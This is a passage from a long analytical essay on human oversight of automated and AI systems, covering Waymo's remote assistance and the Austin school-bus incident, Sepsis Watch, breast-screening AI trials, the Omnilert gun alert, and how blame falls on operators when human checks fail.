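2. What else can the person see?
3. Can the person refuse to answer, or stop the system?
4. Does the person learn what happened afterwards?

A smoke detector is at one end of the scale. It responds only to what its maker chose, cannot withhold a reading, and works the same way whether or not there was a fire the day before. A hospital radiologist is near the other end, even though colleagues choose the questions. If a surgeon asks whether an image shows a broken rib, the radiologist may notice a shadow on the lung, ask for another view, tell the surgeon it is the wrong question, and later find out what the operation revealed.

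The form of a question limits what an operator can report in answer to it. An operator who can reply only "yes" or "no" cannot mention a hazard that the question leaves out, even if they can see it. The power to refuse or to stop the system matters most in that situation. Operators also learn from outcomes, so one who never hears the result may repeat a mistake for years.

Human oversight requires understanding, which operators gain by seeing the wider situation and learning the outcome. Operators also have a form of control when they can frame the question, and another when they are free to refuse it. Many jobs meet some of these conditions well and others poorly, so by this test an operator can be a sensor to a greater or lesser degree.

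### How remote assistance works

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the car initiates every request for remote assistance. When its driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of agents, and the system matches it with an available agent certified for that kind of request. The agent reviews the scene and enters an answer. The car's software determines whether to use the answer, and the agent returns to the pool to wait for a request from another car.

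According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, when the company had 3,000 cars. No agent continuously watches a car or a group of cars. Waymo says an agent knows nothing about a car until the car sends a request, although Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes the agents as "overseeing" the fleet.

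More detail emerged after US senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Their replies describe similar arrangements. According to *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the company's driverless trucks should pull off the freeway or carry out another safe manoeuvre if nobody answers a request. Waymo told Markey that its agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Advice reaches the car within seconds on average, and the software resolves the great majority of requests before an agent answers.

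*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help its agents can give. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, while the cars provide more than 400,000 rides and drive more than four million miles. That leaves less than two minutes of an agent's time per ride, or per ten miles of driving, even if agents never take a break. This is too little time for agents to be driving the cars remotely, but they could still be making a few important decisions on many rides.

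Other companies give their staff different powers. Motional's agents can see through the car's outside cameras and sensors, but not into the cabin, and can approve the car's proposed plan or suggest another. Zoox's staff can see which actions the software intends to take. Tesla's staff can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 mph. These differences matter for the test because someone who approves a plan can object to what the car is about to do, while someone who labels an object may not know how the car will use the label.

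### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus to stop traffic. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while children were boarding.

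An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. There was no crash. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined the probable cause.

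| Question | The agent in Austin |
|---|---|
| Who framed the question? | Waymo's software |
| What else could the agent see? | Not yet public; Waymo's agents normally have camera views and sensor data |
| Could the agent refuse, or stop the car? | Agents can log out or escalate a problem, but cannot drive; a "yes" would presumably have kept the car waiting |
| Did the agent learn the outcome? | Not yet public; agents normally go straight on to another car, and supervisors review a sample of their answers |

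The agent's role was close to that of a sensor, whereas a person standing at the kerb would probably have just said that children were getting on a bus. The wording of the prompt made things worse because it asked about the vehicle and its signals together. A "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not make out the signals. Each of these should lead to a different action, and in the last case the car should stay where it is. The NTSB has not said which the agent meant, or whether the agent could have answered "unsure".

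Markey asks in his report whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the pictures. Neither seems a likely explanation. The agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, and the bus was standing still. The median doesn't rule out a bad connection that morning, but the seconds a person takes to look and reply usually add much more delay than the connection does.

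It is also uncertain how much the agent's answer mattered. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes earlier incidents to a software release from August 2025. Waymo cars would stop for a school bus, but the software sometimes calculated that they were in the bus's way and moved them on. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The filing does not mention remote assistance. The order of events in Austin suggests that the agent's "no" caused the car to move, but investigators still have to rule out that the software would have moved it anyway.

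On 6 November 2026 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the correction worked. Most of the reported violations came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) links the January incident to this investigation, but nobody has published how many of the other violations involved a remote agent. If several did, correcting how the software yields to buses could not have prevented those violations.

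Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). This is encouraging, although a car can break the law without being cited. Human drivers in Austin also did poorly. Five of them, none with a remote agent, passed the same bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one after.

### Could the car have rejected the answer?

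All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo's letter gives the example of a car that waits to follow a suggested path because its software has detected a cyclist about to cross that path. Markey's report argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances, since the car acted on a wrong answer.

The assurance may be true of paths and still offer little protection here. When an agent suggests a path, the car can compare it with what its own sensors detect, and a cyclist in the way is a reason to refuse. When an agent supplies a fact, the car can reject it only if the software already has good evidence about the same fact. Suppose that agents give the wrong answer 1% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. The software should then revise its estimate as follows:

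odds after a "no" = odds before × (chance of a "no" if the signals are on) / (chance of a "no" if they are off)

| Estimated chance that the signals are on | The same chance after a "no" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 99% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91% |

If the software assigned the signals a probability of 99.9%, there would be an excellent reason to reject the agent's answer. At 50%, there would be almost none, and uncertainty is a common reason for requesting help. (Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed.) The car can also wait without rejecting the answer, and at 90% it should, because the remaining 8% chance that children are crossing is far too high to justify saving a minute. These figures assume that the agent's errors are independent of the software's, but glare that hides the lights from the camera would hide them from both the agent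 and the software.

The safeguard could also miss a car passing a stopped bus, since a check for obstacles along the path might find nothing wrong if the car can get by without a collision. The law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from where nobody can see them. Waymo pointed out in its recall filing that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars passed buses, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove the need to wait.

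Commentators disagree about what to call a person with this much influence. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares the job to air traffic control, because agents provide context and the car's software steers. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that supplying "one additional input" is enough to make someone a driver. He suggests that a car waiting for help drops to a lower level of automation for a few tens of seconds. Neither description quite fits the Austin agent. The agent may have determined whether the car moved without being able to give unprompted instructions, as an air traffic controller following many aircraft can, or to see that the car was moving and brake, as a driver can.

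### What a narrow question gains and loses

Asking people narrow questions has advantages. People miss more during long, uneventful watches, and nobody could usefully watch 43 cars, the number Waymo had for each agent on duty. A request directs the agent's attention to one car when help may be useful. Breaks are also easy, because a tired Waymo agent can log out and the system sends the next request to somebody else, whereas Norfolk Southern's lone analyst had no such relief.

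It is also easier to train agents to answer narrow questions and to check their answers. Waymo trains its agents on replays of recorded events and requires them to pass a test for each type of request before they handle real ones. A question such as whether a bus had its signals on has a right answer, so a company can measure how often its agents get it wrong. It would be much harder to score someone who was told only to watch the fleet.

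None of the letters gives an error rate, however, and even a very low one could produce many wrong answers. If Waymo's agents answered one question per ride and were right 99.9% of the time, they would give about 400 wrong answers a week. Most would probably be harmless, such as a mistake about whether a car needs cleaning, but the company needs to know which ones are harmful.

Working conditions could also push agents towards particular mistakes. Waymo measures their performance by "correctness and handling time", so an agent who studies a picture for longer may improve on correctness but score worse on handling time. Only Waymo knows what share of prompts about school buses concern buses whose signals are off, but if most do, agents may become more inclined to answer "no", as observers do in visual searches when targets are rare.

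Feedback is limited too. Team leaders coach Waymo's agents every month and review a sample of their cases. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. This should stop agents from repeating errors that a supervisor has found, but it also gives them a reason not to report others. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, turns badly handled cases into simulations and counsels the agent individually, though it dismisses agents whose mistakes persist or are serious enough.

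Operators who become sensors mainly lose context. A driver approaching a stopped bus notices the children on the pavement, the time of day and the cars ignoring the signals, and adjusts to them. The prompt in Austin had no place for any of this, and its wording gave no indication that the car might drive on. An agent can explain afterwards why they answered "no", but not why the software combined two questions, why a single answer was enough or why the car then moved. Blaming the agent for the whole event therefore holds them accountable for decisions that other people made.

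### People who know more than the form allows

Field workers who gather data for AI systems may see a great deal but be able to pass on very little of it. In *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (2022), Nithya Sambasivan and Rajesh Veeraraghavan interviewed developers building AI for places with few resources. The developers wanted expert knowledge in their models, but they often treated field experts as mere data collectors. Some regarded them as lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to improve the data through surveillance and game-like rewards.

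A health worker who visits a family may know that a child missed a check-up because the road flooded. If the form has only a box for "missed", the developer receives a correct record without the reason. Monitoring the health worker more closely would not recover it. The study examined how developers thought about these workers, so it does not show how much useful knowledge the developers' models missed.

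Remote assistance can serve the same purpose. Motional told Markey that plans reviewed by its agents can become training data, which should reduce the need for assistance. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, a change the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. If this continues, software will handle the routine questions and leave people with the strange ones, just as Bainbridge's operators were left with the tasks that nobody could automate.

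Some people who work from a machine's data do much more than supply answers. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Same Data Differently*, interviewed 12 officials in China who supervise people serving sentences outside prison, and 26 people under such supervision. Most of the supervised people wore GPS ankle monitors. The system alerts an official when somebody crosses a boundary or a device stops transmitting, but it doesn't show why. The person may have broken the rules, or the GPS reading may have drifted.

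The officials start from the alert and work out what probably happened. They consider how far and for how long the person strayed, whether the person seemed to be heading home, and whether the signal was lost in an underground garage. If they still aren't sure, they watch for a while, then telephone the person, ask for evidence, and escalate only when a pattern builds up. Software sets the initial question here too, but an official can replace it with a better one and has several ways to answer it. The officials are not sensors by the four-question test.

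Officials' freedom to interpret alerts has a drawback for the people they supervise, who see the records and the penalties but rarely the reasoning. Officials often overlooked brief crossings and small delays, but many supervised people believed the system was automatic and unforgiving. Some stood near the edge of their permitted area to see how far the GPS drifted, while others avoided the edge or gave up ordinary activities. Officials can also misread the context. One who reads repeated small delays as a sign of a bad attitude may be right, or may be punishing someone for an unreliable bus. Meng and colleagues relied on what people recalled in interviews and did not check whether the officials' interpretations were correct. They suggest recording why an official ignored, checked or escalated each alert, so that somebody else could review the decision.

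### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch usable

Duke University Hospital's experience with its sepsis model suggests that interpretation can also determine whether people use a machine at all. Elish's *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018) describes the system, Sepsis Watch, shortly before its launch. Its developers built and tested the model using the records of 51,697 hospital admissions. The model classes each patient as no risk, low risk, high risk or septic. A clinician can open a patient's record to see how the score has changed and which tests and drugs the patient has had, then add the patient to a list that tracks treatment.

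The hospital had reason to doubt that clinicians would respond to warnings, because nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier system. Physicians also had no simple way to check a warning, since no single test confirms that sepsis is beginning. The team made rapid response nurses the link between the model and emergency department physicians.

This put the nurses in an awkward position. Some physicians were indifferent to the warnings or suspicious of them, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked the nurse practitioner Dina Sarro why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". PS News (2023) reports that the arrangement also upset the usual order between physicians and nurses, because nurses were now bringing physicians predictions about their own patients.

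In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call what the nurses did next "repair work". The nurses smoothed relations between the professions and developed new routines for passing on the warnings. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that they drew on their knowledge of the team's schedules. None of this was part of the software, and Elish and Watkins argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work.

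A nurse who only read the scores over the telephone would have been the "transducer" that Bainbridge described, and the hospital could have replaced her with an automatic message. The Duke nurses could look into a case before deciding whether to call, choose how to present it, and follow the patient's treatment on the list. They did not frame the original question and could not see the model's reasons, but they had a good deal of control over what happened next.

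The evidence that the nurses made the system acceptable to physicians is stronger than the evidence for any claim about patients. Physicians may accept a warning that is wrong, and a persuasive nurse may make the error harder for them to notice. The research consists mainly of interviews and observation, and it includes no comparison with a hospital where the same model sent its warnings directly to physicians. Elish was also close to the project, having co-authored *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), a case study of Sepsis Watch by the Duke team.

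### When the machine measures the operator

Automated systems can also collect data from operators without asking them anything. Cameras can follow an operator's gaze, and sensors can record heart rate, breathing or the brain's electrical activity. Tesla told Markey that its software detects when its remote operators are inattentive or distracted. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) reviews a more ambitious use, in which software estimates the mental state of a person supervising a swarm of drones and gives the drones more autonomy when that person seems overloaded.

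This could help with problems that operators are poor at judging themselves. An operator who is losing concentration may not realise it, and software that takes over some of the work could prevent a missed alert. But the system determines what to measure, takes the reading and acts on it, and the operator may not know why their share of the work has changed. Longo warns that this could leave operators less aware of the situation and give them less practice with hard cases, while they remain responsible for the result.

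Employers may also use the readings for other purposes, such as ranking staff or deciding whom to promote, and employees may not feel free to refuse. Longo's report reviews other people's research and gives no figures for how often this happens. Longo also warns that if software treats one pattern of attention as normal, it may misread a neurodivergent operator who is working well, then reduce their control or bring in closer supervision.

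## Does adding a human check make the whole system more reliable?

Organisations keep people beside monitoring systems largely because two checks seem safer than one, and sometimes they are much safer. Suppose a machine misses 5% of real events and a person misses 10%. If the person's misses are independent of the machine's, both miss only 0.5% of real events (10% of 5%), so the person catches nine-tenths of what the machine misses.

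Few pairs of checkers are that independent. More generally,

share both miss = (share the machine misses) × (share of those that the person also misses)

If a machine misses 5% of events, and the person checking it trusts it and catches only 20% of those, the check reduces missed events only from 5% to 4%. An employer could easily overlook this, because the person might still miss only 10% of events overall (80% of those the machine misses and about 6% of those it catches). A test that measured only this overall rate would give the same score to someone who also missed 10% of events but judged them independently of the machine.

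The effect on false alarms depends on how the organisation combines the machine's answer with the person's. Suppose the machine wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the person wrongly flags 2%, again independently.

| Who has to raise the alarm | Real events missed | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 5% | 5% |
| Person alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either of them | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| Both of them | 14.5% | 0.1% |

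"A human check" can mean the arrangement in either of the last two rows. The bottom row describes a person who reviews only the machine's alerts. That person can cancel false alarms but never sees the events the machine missed, and will add some misses by cancelling true alerts. Deference makes this arrangement less reliable too, because a reviewer who approves 80% of the machine's false alarms leaves 4% of harmless cases flagged instead of 0.1%.

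### Why people and machines miss the same things

A person and a machine that examine the same picture will both miss an event that the picture doesn't show. If two in every hundred events leave no visible trace, and the checkers are otherwise independent and have the same overall miss rates as before, about 2.2% of events will get past both. That is more than four times the original 0.5%, even though neither checker has deferred to the other.

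Breast screening offers a way to measure the overlap because some cancers, called interval cancers, are found after a clear screening and before the next one. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images for 46 interval cancers and judged that 19 (41%) had shown no sign of cancer. An AI model marked the right place in 16 of the 46 cases and the wrong place in 11, so it could have given radiologists a useful prompt to look again in about a third of the cases.

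*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows the same overlap in errors. The AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result. If the AI's errors were unrelated to the radiologists', the percentages would be about equal. Some of the gap doesn't reflect errors, since a few interval cancers may have been too small to see or may not have existed at the time of screening.

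Shared training can also lead the human and the model to make the same errors. A model trained on cases labelled by experts may pick up the experts' blind spots along with their skill. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where people and AI may agree because they rely on the same literature, datasets or conventional assumptions.

A person and a machine may also miss the same problem because both are working from the same narrow question. In one experiment, 83% of radiologists searching chest scans for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested four language models for the same weakness, using 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and an unrelated life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the dangerous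 finding nearly every time when told to report everything significant, but in only 8% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

A radiologist who is also thinking about the nodule might not notice the omission. Shin did not test people and models together, the models are no longer current, and one leading model in his wider set was mostly unaffected. But in a test of his remedy on 24 cases, a separate AI reviewer given an open-ended question recovered every omitted finding. This suggests that a second checker, even another machine, can add a good deal when it is given a different question.

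All this overlap would exist even if people never deferred to machines. Automation bias adds to it.

### People and AI in joint experiments

We need experiments to find out how well people and AI do together, because the arithmetic shows only what is possible. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, most of them on AI that did not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone later covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. Both analyses report differences in units of standard deviations.

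| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of +0.53 means that an average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. An organisation should therefore expect an improvement when it adds AI to a person's job, but it may get worse answers if it adds a person to a strong AI system.

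*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in the earlier analysis, human-AI combinations usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the person, and better than either alone when the person was stronger.

A capable person who checks a more accurate AI's answers can make the final results less accurate. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the person overrules 5 of its 10 wrong answers and 8 of its 90 right ones. The person has corrected half the AI's errors, but the number of correct answers has fallen to 87. An accuracy score counts every error equally, however, and in high-stakes work this could still be a good trade if the five corrected errors were missed cancers and the eight new ones were unnecessary follow-up appointments.

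The negative result rests on much less evidence than the positive one. In the 2026 analysis, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and those came from 54 experiments. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the deficit from 0.35 to 0.20. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores also overstates that partner's advantage, because some of its lead will be luck. The experiments covered many kinds of task, including creative ones, so the averages are a poor guide to how often a control-room operator would catch a rare failure.

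Human–AI combinations did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and do not claim that dividing the work caused the improvement. Feedback may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 studies behind the earlier meta-analysis and found that most had overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling participants how their decisions turned out. Joint performance appeared better in the studies that gave this feedback, but the evidence is tentative.

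### How a breast-screening trial divided the work

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the MASAI trial, which tested a new division of labour between radiologists and AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women either to that arrangement or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

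Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, without a significant increase in false positives. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that they did this with 44% fewer readings. That reduction implies that only about 12% of examinations had two readers.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result, the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. *European Cancer Prevention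 Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

Radiologists with AI support found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers might have surfaced at the next screening or later, and finding them early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. The European panel is optimistic about the extra detections because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but that calculation counts every extra cancer as a success, including any that would have been harmless. Results from later screening rounds would help to show how many were harmless.

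The MASAI trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. No group had AI read the images alone, so the trial shows that AI improved the radiologists' work, but not how much the radiologists improved on what AI would have done alone.

A separate trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to answering that. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Adding a radiologist to the AI would then find about 6% more cancers, although the margins of error overlap. The trial also added AI to the usual two radiologists, who could not defer to it because they did not see its results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the three together outperformed the two radiologists alone.

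People may also help by rejecting false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared AI with the first human reader at five screening services. The AI detected more cancers than the reader (9.33 versus 7.54 per thousand women), but it would also have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% versus 5.5%).

MASAI improved detection even though the radiologists could see the AI's marks and so were not checking independently. It used the AI's score to decide where a second radiologist would be most useful. The disadvantage was that cancers in low-scoring mammograms had one radiologist looking for them instead of two. The interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings, suggest that this disadvantage did not outweigh the benefit of the new arrangement.

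### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A woman whom radiologists recall by mistake has more tests before anyone treats her for cancer, but police can respond to a mistaken gun alert within minutes. Baltimore County's public schools in Maryland use software called Omnilert to search security camera images for guns. On 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of crisps. Police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

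Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this sequence:

| Time | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert | Sent an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator from the county police | Reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 pm | The school's principal | Reported the alert to the school's police officer |
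| Soon afterwards | The school's police officer | Called the local precinct, because it was after school hours |
| 7:23 pm | First officer from the precinct | Arrived in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The school system's planned review worked well. Three people looked at the alert and cancelled it within about two minutes, but the principal did not know it had been cancelled and passed it on eleven minutes later. County police officers then went to the school, even though one of the three people who had cancelled the alert worked with the county police.

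Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, quoting the resulting report, says fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it as a text message, followed the link and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

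School officials say they notified other staff only for awareness, but anyone who received a notification could call the police. If each of fifteen people has a 1% chance of mistakenly acting on a cancelled alert, independently of the others, there is a 14% chance that at least one will. Notifying more people makes it more likely that someone reports a real gun, but also that armed officers respond to a false alarm.

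In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the students' lawyers allege that Omnilert's own reviewers missed the error and forwarded the alert, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*. The official timeline does not cover this additional check. The group's *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) adds that the alert gave a 90% probability of a gun. If so, the figure may have misled people badly. The inspector general found that the schools had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. Alerts with high scores could be right more often than the rest, but nobody has published figures showing whether they are.

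Omnilert apologised to the students and defended its approach. The company said it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. It said the quick cancellation was "exactly why human review matters", as WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) reports. This is a fair description of the first review. But Omnilert's design allows many false alarms and depends on people to stop them, so the safeguard can fail if there is even one way for an alarm to reach the police unchecked.

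WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased against students of colour. Allen's grandfather disagrees. He has also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white, a question no one can answer by examining the software.

### Can an extra safeguard cause an accident?

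The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that extra safeguards can create new ways to fail. He focused on systems that are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. A safeguard adds another part and more connections. In one of his examples, the 1966 accident at the Fermi nuclear reactor near Detroit, a piece of metal that the designers had added for safety came loose, blocked coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

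The political scientist Scott Sagan later described two ways that extra checkers can cause trouble by changing how people behave. Each checker may take less care because they know somebody else is checking, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. The added risk can outweigh the benefit of the extra check. Suppose a company buys a cheaper machine that misses 10% of events instead of 5%, because a person will be checking it. If that person catches only 20% of the misses, the pair misses 8% of events, more than the 5% the better machine would have missed alone.

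Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more optimistic in the 1980s. They studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, and used the term "high-reliability organisations" for those that did such work with very few serious accidents. These organisations relied heavily on overlapping human checks. On a carrier, several people watch each landing and talk to one another constantly, and even junior sailors can stop flight operations. In one often-told case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might have sucked it in. Airborne planes had to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a commendation.

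Both schools have trouble proving their case. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar organisations that had suffered accidents, so they could not tell which habits prevented accidents. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) also found many close calls in the history of US nuclear weapons, despite their good safety record. Perrow's theory is hard to disprove, because if a complex plant runs for decades without a disaster, the theory's defenders can say that the disaster has not happened yet.

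The Kenwood case partly fits Perrow's argument, because notifications meant to make the school safer led to the police being called. But the system was not tightly coupled, since the eleven minutes between the cancellation and the principal's report were enough time to call the safety office. The Berkeley research is a better guide here. The overlapping checkers it describes were useful because they knew what the others had seen and decided, and the principal didn't have that information.

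### When a human check adds protection

A human check makes a system safer if

harm from the errors it corrects > harm from the errors it adds + harm from the delay

The person needs some way to catch errors that the machine cannot detect. A nurse can touch the patient, for example, and a radiologist may have earlier scans that the software never received. Even if both have only the same image, the person can help by reading it more accurately or looking for something else. When the machine is more accurate overall, people should overrule it mainly in the kinds of case where they have a record of doing better.

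The person must also be able to see the errors that matter most. If the greatest danger is a gun that the software misses, another reviewer of its alerts won't help catch it. Someone would have to watch at least some of the footage that produced no alert, and the long, uneventful watch would limit how much they noticed.

A correction protects people only if it reaches everyone who might act on the error before they do, and can stop them from acting. At Kenwood, a cancellation in the software did not prevent a telephone call.

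Until tests show what the person adds, buyers should judge the machine as strictly as if nobody were checking it. Those tests need to focus on the machine's errors. If the machine misses 5% of events, a trial with 100 real events will include only about five misses, too few to measure how many the person catches. A trial with 1,000 would include about 50. Employers would also need to repeat the tests, because the machine will change and people's unaided skill may change too, although the colonoscopy studies disagree about how much.

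## Who answers when the operator and the machine both fail?

When a person and a machine miss the same event, the operator, the employer and the manufacturer can each argue that somebody else should have caught it. Philosophers and criminal lawyers generally hold that someone can be blamed for a harm only if they knew what was happening or could have found out, had enough control to change the outcome, and had a fair chance to act differently, given their training, the time available and the other demands on them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in the 1960s that punishing people who lacked that chance is unfair, even if it would deter others.

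Someone can also be to blame for an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly but is to blame for setting off. Similarly, an operator who was helpless during an accident may be at fault for something they did a month before, and so may the manager who drew up the roster.

Each of the three changes to the operator's job weakens these conditions in a different way:

| Operator | Knowledge | Control | Fair chance to act otherwise |
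|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilled | Sees that something is wrong, but may not know why | Has the controls, but may lack the skill to use them | Poor if the employer let practice lapse |
| Overloaded | Could know about any one alert, but not all of them | Can act on the alerts they reach | Poor if nobody else could take some of the work |
| Used as a sensor | Limited to what the machine shows and asks | Controls the answer, but not what follows | Often good for the answer, absent for the rest |

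If a process operator can no longer bring a plant to a steady state by hand, and the employer has offered no manual practice for ten years, most of the blame belongs to the employer. The operator would bear more of the blame if they had skipped simulator sessions, or knew they were badly out of practice and told nobody. But people often don't discover that they have lost a skill until they need it, and the employer is better placed to test for the loss.

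An overloaded operator is easy to blame unfairly, because an investigator looks at a single missed alert and already knows that it mattered. In the worked example of a detector that gives 509 alerts, an operator working without a pause still leaves about five true alerts unexamined each shift. Nobody can fairly blame them for all five, but they remain answerable for choosing sensibly which alerts to examine, and perhaps for reporting that one person can't do the work.

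Someone whose only job is to answer questions still has to answer them carefully. If the agent in the Austin school-bus case had guessed without looking at the picture, they would be to blame for the guess but not for the rest of the event.

### Blaming the nearest person, or nobody

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that operators often take the blame for failures over which they had limited control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the operator. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, notes in its summary of the idea that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

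Two of Elish's main cases are the loss of Air France flight 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators wrongly concluded that it had closed. Another instrument indicated that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

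The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious one. It also criticised the operators' training and procedures, the control room's design and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Summarising the finding as "operator error" leaves out these other criticisms.

Elish studied a few prominent accidents and their press coverage, which is enough to show that the pattern exists but not how common it is. Whether an operator is in a moral crumple zone also depends on how much control they really had, which is often disputed.

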